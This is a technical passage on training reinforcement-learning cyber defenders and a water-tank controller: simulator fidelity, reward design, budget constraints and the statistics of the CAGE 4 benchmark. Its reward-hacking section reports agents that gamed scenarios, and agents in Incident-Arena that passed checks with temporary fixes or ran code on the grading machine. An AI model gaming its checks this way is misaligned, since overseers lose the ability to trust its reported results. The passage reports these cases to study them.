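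Observations cause problems when the designer copies them from the simulator's own records. Hicks and colleagues call these "magic" observations. A typical one is a bit that shows whether a machine is compromised, which no real monitoring tool can reliably supply. An agent trained with it learns to treat a machine with no warning as clean. Nyberg and colleagues had a related problem with their first version of the command that isolates a machine from the network. The command also stopped the machine's alerts from reaching the monitoring server, so the defender could not see what was happening there. An agent that had always received every alert in training would take the absence of alerts as a sign that the machine was safe.

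The most common false lesson an agent learns about actions is that every command it sends is carried out. On the 37-machine network, some commands failed because the monitoring system's queues were full. Similarly, in the fourth CAGE Challenge, a *Restore* command has no effect if the agent is busy. The simulated staff also turned machines back on after the defender had shut them down, until the researchers removed that ability. The researchers also had to remove an action for deleting compromised user accounts, because the attacker mostly took over the root account, and deleting that account breaks the machine.

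A badly chosen reward can ruin training even if the rest of the simulator is sound. If the reward depends only on the number of intrusions, the agent can learn to lock every account, which also shuts out legitimate users.

### When the same alerts need different responses

Suppose the office-network agent sees only the current step's alerts, which show user machine 3 scanning a server. In one history, an alert six steps ago reported an exploit on machine 3, so the scan is probably an intruder looking for the next target and the agent should restore the machine. In another history, there was no such alert, and an administrator is running a routine check. Du and Kiekintveld included such a check in their emulated network, and its scan looks the same as an attacker's.

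A policy $\pi(a \mid o)$ that depends only on the current observation $o$ must treat both cases alike. Suppose restoring the machine carries a penalty of 1, ignoring an intruder eventually carries a penalty of 10, and one scan in twenty comes from an intruder. The average penalty per scan is then 1 for always restoring and 0.5 for never restoring. A policy that could distinguish the two histories would restore only when necessary and average 0.05. More training cannot bring the memoryless policy's average below 0.5.

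Stacking the last ten observations solves the problem in this example, because the exploit alert is then part of the input. But the input grows from 52 bits to 520, and an exploit from eleven steps ago is still lost. A recurrent network has no fixed cut-off, but it has to learn during training which events to remember.

The defender can also use history to infer what kind of attacker is present. Du and Kiekintveld's cautious attacker leaves a machine at the first sign of a decoy, so decoys that use few resources work well. Their opportunistic attacker often continues despite such signs, so the defender has to isolate machines quickly. Because the early alerts can be identical, their agent has an extra network that predicts the attacker's next move from recent observations and actions. In a simplified version of the agent, removing this network raised the average loss from 62 to 78 against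 the cautious attacker and from 48 to 58 against the opportunistic one. These differences are about as large as the spread between training runs, so the evidence for this design is suggestive at best.

### How often researchers get the model wrong

McFadden and colleagues looked for 11 pitfalls in 66 papers on DRL for security, and six of those pitfalls concern the simulator or how the task is modelled.

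| Pitfall | Clear cases | Milder cases |
|---|---|---|
| The paper leaves part of the decision process undefined | 4 | 35 |
| The model breaks the Markov assumption or misrepresents the security task | 17 | 6 |
| The model treats a partially observable task as fully observable | 20 | 20 |
| The environment is contrived or too simple | 12 | 15 |
| Training or use requires something that a real deployment can't supply | 10 | 9 |
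| The model ignores changes in attackers or systems | 23 | 13 |

Twenty-two papers left the state space unclear, making it the most common omission. Without a clear description of it, a reader can't check whether the agent is using "magic" information. Eight of the 40 papers with a partial-observability problem acknowledged it but did nothing about it. The reviewers gave papers the benefit of the doubt in ambiguous cases, so the true numbers may be somewhat higher.

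Designers cause some partial observability themselves. McFadden and colleagues re-examined Link, an agent that tests websites for cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker plant a script in a page that other people will open. Link builds an attack string piece by piece, and its state represented that string with 47 numbers. A single number stood for several different HTML tags, such as those for images and videos, so different strings could look identical to the agent. Giving each tag its own number raised the total to 53, and the average share of vulnerabilities found rose from 75.2 to 85.3 per cent over 20 runs. The 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap widely (59.4 to 90.9 and 76.7 to 94.0), so the size of the gain is uncertain. The change was simple, though, and didn't require giving the agent memory, which is for information it can't see at the time. Here the information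 was already available, and the designers only had to stop merging it.

### Simulating a water tank

Physical plants have an advantage over networks, because engineers can usually write down the equations. For the water tank, with floor area $A$ and water level $h$,

$$A\,\frac{dh}{dt} = K\sqrt{\Delta p} - q_{\text{out}}$$

Here $\Delta p$ is the pressure drop across the open inlet valve and $q_{\text{out}}$ is the flow the pump removes. $K$ is the valve coefficient, the flow in cubic metres per hour when the pressure drop is 1 bar.

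Suppose the tank's floor is 1 square metre, the pressure drop is 1 bar and the simulator uses $K = 2.4$, but the real valve has $K = 3.0$. With the pump off, the simulated level rises 4 cm a minute and the real level 5 cm. With the pump drawing 1.8 cubic metres an hour, the simulated level rises 1 cm a minute and the real level 2 cm. The simulator's coefficient is a fifth too low, but its predicted rise is half the real one, because the rate of rise depends on the difference between inflow and outflow.

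Now suppose the agent acts once a minute and earns more reward the fuller the tank is, with a large penalty for overflow. With the pump off, it learns to leave the valve open whenever the water is at least 4 cm below the rim. This works perfectly in the simulator, but in the real tank the water rises 5 cm and spills over.

System identification means estimating such numbers from measurements. The engineer opens the valve with the pump off, records the levels $h_i$, and picks the coefficient whose predictions $\hat{h}_i(K)$ fit them best:

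$$\hat{K} = \arg\min_K \sum_i \left(h_i - \hat{h}_i(K)\right)^2$$

A rise of 50 cm in ten minutes gives $K = 3.0$. The engineer should then check the fitted model on recordings not used in the fit. The choice of experiment also matters. If the pump always ran at the same speed while the valve was open, and the pressure never changed, the recordings determine only the difference between inflow and outflow, so a larger valve coefficient with a stronger pump would fit them equally well.

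Some model error remains even after a good fit because the equation omits some physical effects. The valve may stick or take several seconds to close, and the supply pressure may fall when another tank is filling. A fitted $K$ can compensate for some of these effects under the test conditions but be wrong under other conditions.

Domain randomisation deals with the remaining uncertainty by training on many versions of the plant. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws a new coefficient, say evenly from between 2.4 and 3.6, and training looks for the policy with the best average return over all of them:

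$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{K \sim U(2.4,\,3.6)}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\left[G_0 \mid \pi, K\right]\right]$$

At $K = 3.6$ the level rises 6 cm a minute, so a cautious agent learns to leave the valve open only when the water is at least 6 cm below the rim. Because $K$ is unknown, the agent keeps the real tank a little lower than necessary. An agent with memory can do better by estimating $K$ from how fast the tank fills.

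The method prepares the agent for a valve that sticks only if some of the simulated valves stick. Training also maximises average reward across the simulated tanks, so if the overflow penalty is small enough, the agent can score higher by leaving the valve open at 5.9 cm, even though the 5 per cent of tanks with the largest coefficients then overflow.

McFadden and colleagues also recommend domain randomisation for security agents, and Nyberg and colleagues' noisy alerts are an example. On the emulated network with staff present, the false-alert rate for each type of attack signal averaged 3.3 per cent per step, over three times the rate used in training. This may partly explain why the noise-trained agent still acted too often. The noise setting can also change which method looks better. In *The MAL Simulator*, Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues (2026) found that a hand-written rule beat their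 trained defenders when alerts were perfect, but one of the trained defenders had the lowest cost when alerts were noisy.

CyGIL is the nearest equivalent to system identification for networks. *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Li, El Rami and colleagues, 2023) describes how it is designed to generate a simulator automatically from an emulated network.

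### Existing network simulators

*Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) lists 16 platforms comparable to its own. The table compares four of the main ones for training defenders.

| Simulator | What it represents | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Yawning Titan | A graph of identical nodes, each with a set chance of falling to an attack | Designed to be fast on minimal hardware |
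| CybORG (second CAGE Challenge) | Individual machines with services, weaknesses and decoys | Slow, though MiniCAGE is up to about 950 times faster |
| PrimAITE | The traffic that machines need to exchange, with normal and hostile activity on each | Probably slower than Yawning Titan, since it simulates more |
| CyberWheel | Routers, subnets and machines with known vulnerabilities, watched by imperfect detectors | Designed for fast training on networks of many sizes |

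Yawning Titan and PrimAITE come from Dstl, the British defence ministry's laboratory, which released PrimAITE with the defence company QinetiQ. According to its documentation, *YAWNING TITAN* (2022) prioritises simplicity, which suits a team that wants to try out an algorithm quickly. Agents trained in it would need extensive adaptation before they could defend a real system.

CyberWheel, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US, has the most realistic observations of the four. The agent sees only what the detectors report, which can be incomplete or wrong. In an example from *Towards a High Fidelity Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents* (Oesch, Chaulagain and colleagues, 2024), one detector misses an attack and another attributes it to the wrong machine. Each simulated attack also corresponds to real commands, which helps a team repeat the scenario on an emulated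 network. The results still depend on the chosen scenarios and on assumptions about the detectors, as *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) points out.

The simulators differ enough that skill in one may not carry over to another. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) moved attacking agents between simulators without retraining them. The agents performed just as well when the simulators were closely matched, but in another case the win rate fell from 60.5 to 45.2 per cent.

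Hicks and colleagues advise starting with the smallest version of the problem that keeps its essential decisions, and checking early that the simulator's observations and the effects of actions match those of real software. They are wary of building a new simulator of medium detail, which can become needlessly complex and still get the real network's behaviour wrong.

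## Writing the reward and the constraints

The office network's reward deducts 0.1 points per step for an infected user machine, 1 for a server or a *Restore*, and 10 for a disruption of the critical server. Training maximises a single number, so these outcomes must all be scored on one scale. But that scale also equates outcomes that few managers would knowingly trade. One disruption of the critical server counts as much as ten restores, or as leaving one user machine infected for 100 steps.

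### What the exchange rates imply

Suppose the attacker holds one user machine and does nothing further with it. Restoring the machine immediately subtracts 1 from the reward and avoids a 0.1 penalty for every step that the machine stays clean, so it raises the total reward only if the machine stays clean for more than ten steps. The best policy therefore leaves the machine infected when ten or fewer steps remain in the episode. Restoring it earlier also lowers the total reward if the attacker usually retakes the machine within ten steps.

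Heavy discounting can remove the incentive to restore. With $\gamma = 0.9$, even an endless run of clean steps is worth at most $0.1/(1-0.9) = 1$, so restoring never increases the agent's return.

A user machine is worth restoring mainly because the attacker can use it to reach the servers. An agent can learn this only from penalties that arrive many steps later. Bates and colleagues list other odd penalties in the same reward. The penalty for an ordinary machine in the operational section is 0.1, the same as for a laptop, although the machine is closer to the critical server. Root access on the critical server carries the same penalty as on any other server, although it puts the attacker much closer to the disruption that carries a penalty of 10. They also think the penalty for *Restore* steers agents away from user machines. Agents trained on this reward restored machines in the server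 section about 57 times per 100-step episode and user machines only about 16 times.

The water tank's reward also sets an exchange rate between low water and overflows. Suppose the controller loses 0.1 points a minute for each centimetre the level is below the set point, and 50 points for each overflow. Keeping a low level one centimetre higher then avoids losing 144 points a day, nearly the penalty for three overflows.

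Working out such rates before training takes a few minutes, but only if the reward is written down in full. McFadden and colleagues found that 10 of the 66 papers they examined did not state the reward clearly. Some penalties are hard to find because they are set in a simulator's code, such as the one for *Restore* in the fourth CAGE Challenge.

### Sparse and dense rewards

One way to avoid bad trade-offs in a reward is to specify fewer of them. A dense reward assigns a value to most states and actions, while a sparse reward gives one only to a few outcomes that match the goal. Bates and colleagues compared five reward designs in two simulators, Yawning Titan and MiniCAGE.

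| Reward | Yawning Titan | MiniCAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no machine is compromised | +1 if no machine is compromised and the attacker is still in the user section |
| Sparse negative | −1 if every machine is compromised | −1 if the attacker disrupts the critical server |
| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above | Both of the above |
| Dense negative | −1 per compromised machine | Not tested |
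| Complex dense negative | −1 per compromised machine, plus charges for actions | The standard reward |

In Yawning Titan, the networks were lines of 2 to 50 machines. The attacker attacked in 90 per cent of steps, and every attack succeeded. The attacker moved first, the defender moved first, or the order varied at random. For each set-up, the researchers trained 25 agents separately and tested each one on 1,000 episodes.

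Agents trained on different rewards can't be compared by their total rewards, so the researchers built a common "ground-truth" score, where lower is better. They count the compromised machines twice in each step, once between the two sides' moves and once at the end, and keep the higher number. If two machines are already compromised and the attacker takes a third, which the defender cleans straight away, the ordinary reward reflects two compromised machines but the ground-truth score is 3.

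They also measured bad episodes, using conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(L) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,L \mid L \ge \mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha}(L)\,\right]$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha}(L)$, the value at risk, is the loss reached only in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. Suppose one defender loses 12 points in every episode, and another loses 5 points in 95 episodes out of 100 and 105 points in the other five. The second defender has the lower average loss, 10 points against 12, but its CVaR at 5 per cent is 105, while the first defender's is 12.

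The results below are for agents trained with PPO. The Yawning Titan figures are averages over all network sizes and move orders, with decoys available to the defender.

| Reward | Yawning Titan, average | Yawning Titan, worst 5% | MiniCAGE, average | MiniCAGE, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 2.87 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 2.00 | 2.16 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
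| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 10.90 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| Dense negative | 6.29 | 6.60 | – | – |
| Complex dense negative | 6.21 | 6.52 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

In Yawning Titan, the two rewards with a positive part clearly did best. On 50 machines with the attacker moving first, all 25 agents trained with each of these rewards reached the best possible score of 0.90, and none of the agents trained with dense rewards did. The same two rewards did best when agents were trained with DQN. Shifting the sparse positive reward down, so that it gave 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise, made little difference in most tests, so the advantage doesn't come from using positive numbers.

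A random move order was much harder. On 50 machines, the sparse positive-negative agents averaged 18.04, but the best of them scored 0.94. The dense agents averaged more than 31, and the best scored about 27. A team using a sparse reward would therefore benefit from training many agents and keeping the best.

The MiniCAGE results are less favourable to the sparse positive reward. Its average was only slightly better than the standard reward's, with overlapping 95 per cent confidence intervals (1.24 to 1.34 and 1.31 to 1.51), and its worst episodes were clearly worse. Its results also varied more between training runs, with a spread of 0.46 against 0.31 on the paper's measure. Agents trained with it mostly confined the attacker to user machines. The attacker gained root access in the server section 1.31 times per episode, compared with 21.80 under the standard reward, but disrupted the critical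 server more often (0.28 times per episode, compared with 0.03).

Bates and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards give more reliable defenders with lower risk. That holds in Yawning Titan, but in MiniCAGE it depends on which failure the owner most wants to avoid. A factory owner whose priority is the critical server would be safer with the standard reward. The researchers suggest that more tuning might fix the sparse agents' bad episodes. They also raise the possibility that the surest way to protect the critical server is to sacrifice the machines in front of it, a tactic they consider untenable on a real network.

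Both kinds of agent also restored machines far too often for a real office. In MiniCAGE, the sparse positive agents used *Restore* in about 66 of every 100 steps. Agents trained on the standard reward, which penalises *Restore*, used it in about 86, and those penalties made up most of the 99 points they lost per episode. In Yawning Titan with the attacker moving first, the successful sparse agents restored a machine at every step.

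### When extra rewards help

Hicks and colleagues also recommend sparse rewards, provided that the agent can feasibly reach the rewarded outcomes. This is easy in network defence because each episode starts with a clean or nearly clean network, so an untrained agent earns the sparse positive reward at once and only has to learn to keep earning it. The problem with the sparse negative reward is that the agent receives a learning signal less often as it improves. Bates and colleagues don't claim that sparse rewards are better in general.

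Suppose a tank controller earns a point only after holding the level within a centimetre of the set point for an hour. An agent that opens and shuts the valve at random will almost never manage that, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. A small reward for moving the level closer to the set point gives it feedback at every step. Adding rewards like this is called reward shaping.

In *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023) argued for reward shaping in network defence on the grounds that penalties for rare breaches teach an agent little about good routine behaviour. They tried adding positive rewards. They found that training was sensitive to both the size of the penalties and their ratios. Three years later, they called the study's results inconclusive.

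One form of shaping avoids changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this is true of a bonus of the form

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$, the potential, is any function that scores how good a state is. Over a long episode, each state's potential is added once and subtracted once, and the discounted bonuses sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$. That total depends only on the starting state, so no policy can increase it. For the office network, $\Phi$ could be minus the number of infected machines. Ignoring discounting, the agent then gains a point for each machine it cleans and loses a point for each one it lets the attacker take. Bates and colleagues regard it as an open question whether such a function is workable when the defender sees only part of the network.

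### Reward hacking

Suppose the designer gives the agent one point for every eviction and deducts nothing when an intruder gets in. An agent that leaves one machine easy to attack can evict the same intruder twenty times and earn twenty points, while an agent that keeps the intruder out earns none. Earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose is called reward hacking.

An agent can exploit a flawed reward without any intent to do so. Over millions of steps it tries many strange sequences of actions, and if one earns more reward than the intended behaviour, training reinforces it. A defender that locks every account to prevent intrusions is a simple example.

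A British military research programme ran into this problem in an early proof of concept. Miles and Farmer report in their slides for the 2024 Black Hat security conference, *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence*, that the agent outscored a rules-based defender but "gamed the scenario". They don't explain how. They also list outperforming rules-based agents among the programme's key results, but in this experiment at least, the higher score is weak evidence of better defence.

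A reward function can also reward an action instead of the result it is meant to produce. Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to make a defender more "proactive". The original reward subtracted 20 points for placing a decoy. The model's version added 20 points for placing one and subtracted 5 for doing nothing. The retrained agent placed many more decoys, but the attacker did damage sooner. With the original reward, 95 per cent of episodes lasted more than 15 steps before the first damage, compared with only 11 per cent with the new one.

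After a second request, the model produced a milder version that deducted 5 points for a decoy. Combined with penalties meant to represent a stealthy attacker, this version delayed the damage to 18 steps, compared with 13 for the original decoy deduction. The attacker followed the same script throughout, so only the points differed. Each figure is based on the worst two or three of 50 test episodes, too few to rank the designs with confidence.

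Agents can also exploit the checks on their work. *Incident-Arena* (2026) tested AI agents on repairing faults in computer systems and used a language model to look for suspicious behaviour. In some runs, the agents deliberately used a temporary recovery instead of a lasting fix to pass the checks. In an earlier version of one task, an agent exploited a flaw that let it run its own code on the grading machine.

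Hicks and colleagues advise designers to document the reason for each part of the reward and to keep shaping to a minimum. It also helps to judge the finished agent by measures it was never trained on, such as the ground-truth score or a count of how often it takes each action, which would expose a defender that locks every account.

### Setting a budget instead of a price

Some costs are easier to limit than to price. An operations manager may have no idea how many infected laptops a restore is worth, but can say that more than 50 restores in an episode would be unacceptable. A constrained Markov decision process keeps the two apart:

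$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J_r$ is the expected return, $J_c$ is the expected total cost, such as the number of restores, and $d$ is the limit. The usual way to solve it is with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a price that the algorithm sets for itself:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\left(J_c(\pi) - d\right)$$

For any fixed $\lambda$, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with a charge of $\lambda$ for each unit of cost. After every batch of episodes, the algorithm compares the average cost $\hat{J}_c$ with the limit and adjusts the charge:

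$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_c - d)\right)$$

Suppose the limit is 50 restores, the step size $\eta$ is 0.01 and the penalty $\lambda$ starts at zero. If the first batch averages 355 restores, $\lambda$ rises to 3.05 points per restore. If a later batch averages 30, $\lambda$ falls by 0.2. Ideally, $\lambda$ settles at the lowest value that keeps the average within the limit. Theory guarantees such a solution for simpler policies, but not for neural networks.

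*Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (Silva, 2026) applied the method to the fourth CAGE Challenge. Each 500-step episode had a budget of 50 restores, 10 restores without a visible alert and 20 firewall changes. Agents trained on reward alone exceeded the restore budget in every episode, averaging between 311 and 430 restores depending on the method. A constrained version averaged 15.5 restores and exceeded the budget in about two of 600 episodes (0.3 per cent).

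The multiplier alone does not explain why Silva's constrained agents stay within budget, because a hard cut-off also blocks further restores once the budget runs out. If that cut-off operates during training, the average can hardly exceed 50, and the multiplier is unlikely to rise much. The comparison may also favour the constrained agents because the unconstrained ones may have been poorly trained. Training in the main runs lasted only 200 episodes, or 100,000 steps, whereas Bates and colleagues used 2.5 million steps on a smaller network. A defender that never restored anything would also stay within the budget, so compliance means little without a measure of how well the network was defended.

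### What a limit on the average permits

Silva's more elaborate version averaged 48.2 restores, just under the limit of 50, but exceeded the limit in 13.8 per cent of episodes. The cut-off should have kept those breaches small. Five agents act at the same time, so if one restore is left and all five order one, the total is 54. Without a cut-off, the constraint does not limit the size of a breach.

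Suppose a tank controller may spill no more than 10 litres a day on average. One controller spills 10 litres every day. Another spills nothing for 999 days and 10,000 litres on the next. Both satisfy the constraint exactly. When costs can't be negative, an average of at most $d$ guarantees only that

$$P(C \ge k\,d) \le \frac{1}{k}$$

where $C$ is the cost of a single episode. With a limit of 10 litres a day, this allows a spill of 1,000 litres on one day in a hundred.

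Changing the constraint can help, but the designer has to choose which failures to rule out. If 99 per cent of days must pass without a spill, the first controller fails and the second passes. If CVaR at 1 per cent is limited to 100 litres, the first passes with a CVaR of 10 litres. The second fails because its worst ten days in a thousand include one spill of 10,000 litres, which makes its CVaR 1,000 litres.

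Estimating the tail takes a lot of data. A test of 1,000 simulated days has a 37 per cent chance of missing a disaster that happens on one day in a thousand, and a training batch is usually far smaller. Silva's more elaborate version is meant to give more weight to the worst episode in each batch of eight, but the published formula subtracts a tenth of that episode's reward signal, which would give it slightly less weight.

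During constrained training, the agent also breaks the limit while it learns. The multiplier starts at zero and rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit, so nothing enforces the limit in the first batches unless a separate mechanism does. If the multiplier later falls because the agent has become cautious, the agent may start exceeding the limit again. These violations do no harm in a simulator, but on a real tank each one would cause a flood.

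The trained controller's average also applies only to the simulated tank. If the simulation models the valve incorrectly, the real spills can exceed the limit. A limit that must hold at every step needs a separate mechanism that checks each action while the system runs.

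## Measuring how well a trained agent performs

Researchers usually judge a trained defender by its average total reward over a set of simulated episodes. For teams of defending agents, the standard test is the fourth CAGE Challenge (CAGE 4). The competition closed in May 2024, but researchers still report CAGE 4 scores for new methods. In an audit of the test published in November 2026, Rice and colleagues found that much of the gap between two CAGE 4 scores can have little to do with how well either team protects the network.

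### The CAGE 4 task

*Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, 2025) presents the challenge as a test of whether teams of agents can defend enterprise networks, where a single agent scales badly. The simulated network has between 32 and 128 machines in eight zones. According to Castro and colleagues, three zones belong to a headquarters, four to two deployed networks and one to a contractor. Five agents defend every zone except the contractor's, where the attacker starts. Each agent sees only its own part of the network, but all five receive the same reward. The machines and their services change from one episode to the next, so memorising one layout doesn't help.

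An episode lasts 500 steps and has a planning phase followed by two missions, which change how much each zone matters. Simulated staff use the machines, set off false alerts and occasionally open a phishing email that lets the attacker in. Unlike on the 13-machine network, some actions take more than one step. *Restore* occupies an agent for five steps, *Remove* for three, and inspecting a machine or planting a decoy for two.

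The score is a sum of penalties. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (Singh, Rathbun and colleagues, 2024) lists the main ones as 1 to 3 points when a user can't reach a service and 10 when the attacker disrupts the critical operational service during a mission. Every *Restore* also adds a one-point penalty. In practice no team can reach zero, because the attacker causes about 60 points of damage in the undefended zone. A team that does nothing scores about −6,593.

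### KEEP and H-MARL Expert

Researchers use two learned defenders for comparison, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. Both became standard because their developers released the code and trained weights.

*Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) describes the method behind KEEP. Many earlier defenders took a fixed list of numbers as input, with a block for each machine, and could fail if a machine was added or the list was reordered. KEEP treats the network as a graph, with machines as nodes and their communications as edges. A graph neural network summarises each machine from its own data and its neighbours' data, using the same weights for every machine, and then scores each possible action on that machine. Adding a machine therefore only adds more scores. On the 13-machine network, shuffling the order of the machines changed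 the scores of agents built this way by less than 2 per cent. The score of a version that kept the fixed list fell to −1,951, about the same as choosing actions at random.

In H-MARL Expert, a hand-written rule first picks the type of action, which is recovery if there is evidence of compromise, such as a malicious file, and investigation otherwise. A trained neural network then picks the machine and the exact action. The agents also store each alert until they have dealt with it, because the simulator reports an alert only once.

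KEEP came fifth of 14 in the competition with a score of −193.68, while the winner scored −113.81. King and colleagues call KEEP the best entry that was not a heuristic (a set of hand-written rules), so the four teams ahead of it all used heuristics. None of those four released their code. H-MARL Expert appeared after the competition, and its published score of −129.53 would have placed third.

### Commands that the simulator drops

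The simulator discards any command sent to a busy agent and gives no error message, but it still penalises the discarded *Restore* commands. The observation described in the challenge's documentation doesn't show whether an agent is busy. KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid the problem because their developers found the information elsewhere in the simulator and had the agents wait.

Rice and colleagues measured what this check is worth by switching it off.

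| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Published score | −193.68 | −129.53 |
| Score on the audit's 100 episodes | −187.32 | −136.43 |
| Points lost to *Restore* penalties in those episodes | 77.46 | 37.20 |
| Score with the check for busy agents switched off | −286.90 | −282.41 |
| Score against an attacker focused on disruption | −1,115.65 | −842.76 |

With the check off, H-MARL Expert carried out exactly the same actions in all 100 episodes as it did with the check on, but lost another 146 points. The gap between the two defenders shrank from 50.89 points to 4.49. With the check on, *Restore* penalties account for 40.3 points of the gap, which leaves 10.6 for everything else. Reading the full 50.89 points as damage prevented therefore overestimates the difference about fivefold. A penalty is still reasonable, because restoring a machine on a real network has drawbacks.

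The dropped commands also distorted an experiment on supervision, in which a script stood in for a human supervisor and ordered a *Restore* whenever it detected an infected machine. Against the disruption-focused attacker, KEEP's agents carried out 60.5 per cent of these orders and H-MARL Expert's only 35.8 per cent. Most of the other orders failed because they arrived while the agents were busy. The script recovered 48.7 per cent of the extra damage for KEEP and 14.0 per cent for H-MARL Expert, so H-MARL Expert looked much harder to supervise. When the script waited for idle agents, the figures rose to 67.3 and 58.7 per cent, with overlapping confidence intervals.

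The check also matters during training. In four pairs of training runs, KEEP learned faster without the check for the first 100 updates, but fell behind in every pair from the 200th update on. After 400 updates, KEEP trained without the check scored 250 points lower on average, even when the check was restored for the test. Most teams would inherit a choice like this from existing code without noticing.

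### How much of a score is chance

In these tests, a defender trained with PPO draws each action at random from its policy's probabilities. Setting a seed, the starting number for a random number generator, makes these draws repeatable. The challenge's evaluation script sets a seed for the simulator but not for the policy, so the same command can return different scores. A two-episode test of KEEP gave −196.5 on the first run and −181 on the second.

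To see how much this matters, Rice and colleagues ran KEEP on the same 100 scenarios with four different policy seeds. The standard deviation was 59.39 points between runs of the same scenario and 21.03 between scenarios. Variances add, so the policy's draws, together with everything that followed from them, account for

$$\frac{59.39^2}{59.39^2 + 21.03^2} = 88.9\%$$

of the variation. Some scenarios vary far more than others. The median scenario had a standard deviation of 36.5 points and the most variable one 335.4. Without the five most variable scenarios, the share falls to 72 per cent.

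The overall standard deviation is $s = \sqrt{59.39^2 + 21.03^2} \approx 63$ points. The standard error of an average over $n$ episodes is $s/\sqrt{n}$, or 6.3 points for 100 episodes. First and second place on the leaderboard are 4.65 points apart. If two defenders each play $n$ separate episodes and both vary as much as KEEP, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference between them is

$$1.96\, s\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

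With 100 episodes per defender, the margin of error is 17.5 points, almost four times the 4.65-point gap. Shrinking the margin to match the gap requires about 1,400 episodes per defender. Even then, the test would miss a true gap of 4.65 points about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five requires about 2,900 episodes per defender. The winners' scores may vary less than KEEP's, which would lower these numbers. For example, with H-MARL Expert's standard deviation of about 50 points, the 1,400 episodes would fall to about 900.

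Testing both defenders on the same scenarios is good practice, but it helps little here because it removes only the variation between scenarios. This reduces the number of episodes needed from 1,400 to about 1,250.

The results of the second CAGE Challenge were reported better than those of CAGE 4. Kiely and colleagues ran every entry in the second challenge for 1,000 episodes per condition and published 95 per cent intervals, while the CAGE 4 leaderboard gives only one average per team.

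Whether the policy samples its actions affects the score even more than the seed does. KEEP's score fell from −187 to −552 when it always took its most probable action instead of sampling.

### Retraining the same agent

More test episodes give a better estimate of how one trained agent performs, but not of how well the training method works, because another run of the same method can produce a very different agent.

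Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP three times with different seeds, for 2,000 updates each. They first had to repair its training program, which left some random choices unseeded and replayed the same scenarios at every update. The three agents scored −316.72, −218.71 and −189.97. Four tests of the released agent averaged −191.34, so one retrained agent matched it and the other two did worse. Two of the three were still improving when training stopped, so some of the difference in their scores may be due to how fast each one learned.

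The standard deviation of those three scores is about 66 points. Three runs give only a rough estimate, but it is enough to show the problem. With $m$ training runs and $n$ test episodes for each, the standard error of a method's average score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{train}}^2}{m} + \frac{s^2}{m\,n}}$$

With one training run, the standard error stays at about 66 points however many episodes the team tests. It falls to about 30 with five runs and about 15 with twenty. A team trying to detect a 50-point difference between two methods with this much spread would need about 14 training runs of each just to get the margin of error down to 50 points.

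McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five runs when comparing methods, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims. Plant operators who have already chosen one set of trained weights need to test that agent over many episodes, and repeat the tests whenever anyone retrains it.

### A different attacker

The standard CAGE 4 attacker picks its actions at random, with fixed probabilities that depend on how far it has got with each machine. Singh and colleagues tested the H-MARL Expert defender against three variations of this attacker. It scored −99.54 against a stealthier attacker, −118.16 against a more aggressive one and −173.17 against one that always tried to disrupt the critical service. The defender looks fairly robust from these results.

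Both defenders' losses were about six times higher against the audit's disruption-focused attacker than against the standard one. Rice and colleagues gave this attacker the same actions as the standard attacker and set its probabilities by hand. It moves faster towards full control and disruption, which alone lowered KEEP's score from −187 to −317. It also tends to return to machines it already controls, which lowered the score further to −1,116. A simple defender that could see every infection and restore the machines scored −275 against the same attacker, so most of the damage was avoidable, at least with perfect information. Nobody had trained this attacker to beat either defender, and one that learned to exploit patterns in a particular defender's behaviour might do more damage.

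### Faults in how studies train and evaluate agents

McFadden and colleagues reviewed 66 papers for 11 pitfalls. Every paper had at least two, and the average was 5.8. Five of the pitfalls concern how researchers train agents and attribute the results.

| Pitfall | Clear cases | Milder cases |
|---|---|---|
| The paper omits training settings, such as the learning rate | 21 | 24 |
| The paper doesn't examine variation between training runs | 38 | 6 |
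| The paper doesn't show that learning had levelled off | 28 | 19 |
| The paper doesn't justify using DRL instead of a simpler method | 8 | 21 |
| The gains may come from the task's design, not the trained policy | 15 | 18 |

The reviewers trained 20 defender agents in MiniCAGE with each of four groups of settings. Changing a single setting greatly affected the final score. After 2.5 million steps, two of the groups had roughly levelled off and two were still improving, so comparing them then would partly measure how fast the agents learned. Judging a group by one lucky agent could also be misleading. At 500,000 steps, an agent at the top of one group's confidence interval would have made its settings look second best, even though it scored well above the group's average.

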